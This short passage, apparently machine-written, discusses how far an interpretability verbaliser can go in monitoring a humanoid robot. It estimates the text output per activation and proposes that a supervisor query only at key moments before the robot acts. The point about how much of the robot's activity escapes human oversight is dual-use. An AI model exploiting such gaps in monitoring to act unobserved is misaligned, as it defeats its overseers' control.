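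Anthropic's verbaliser would also produce too much text for anyone to read as the robot moves. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so even one activation per step would produce 10,000 tokens a second at the humanoid's 20 steps a second. A supervisor would have to choose a few moments before the robot acts, such as just before the gripper opens, and ask a narrow question at each one.
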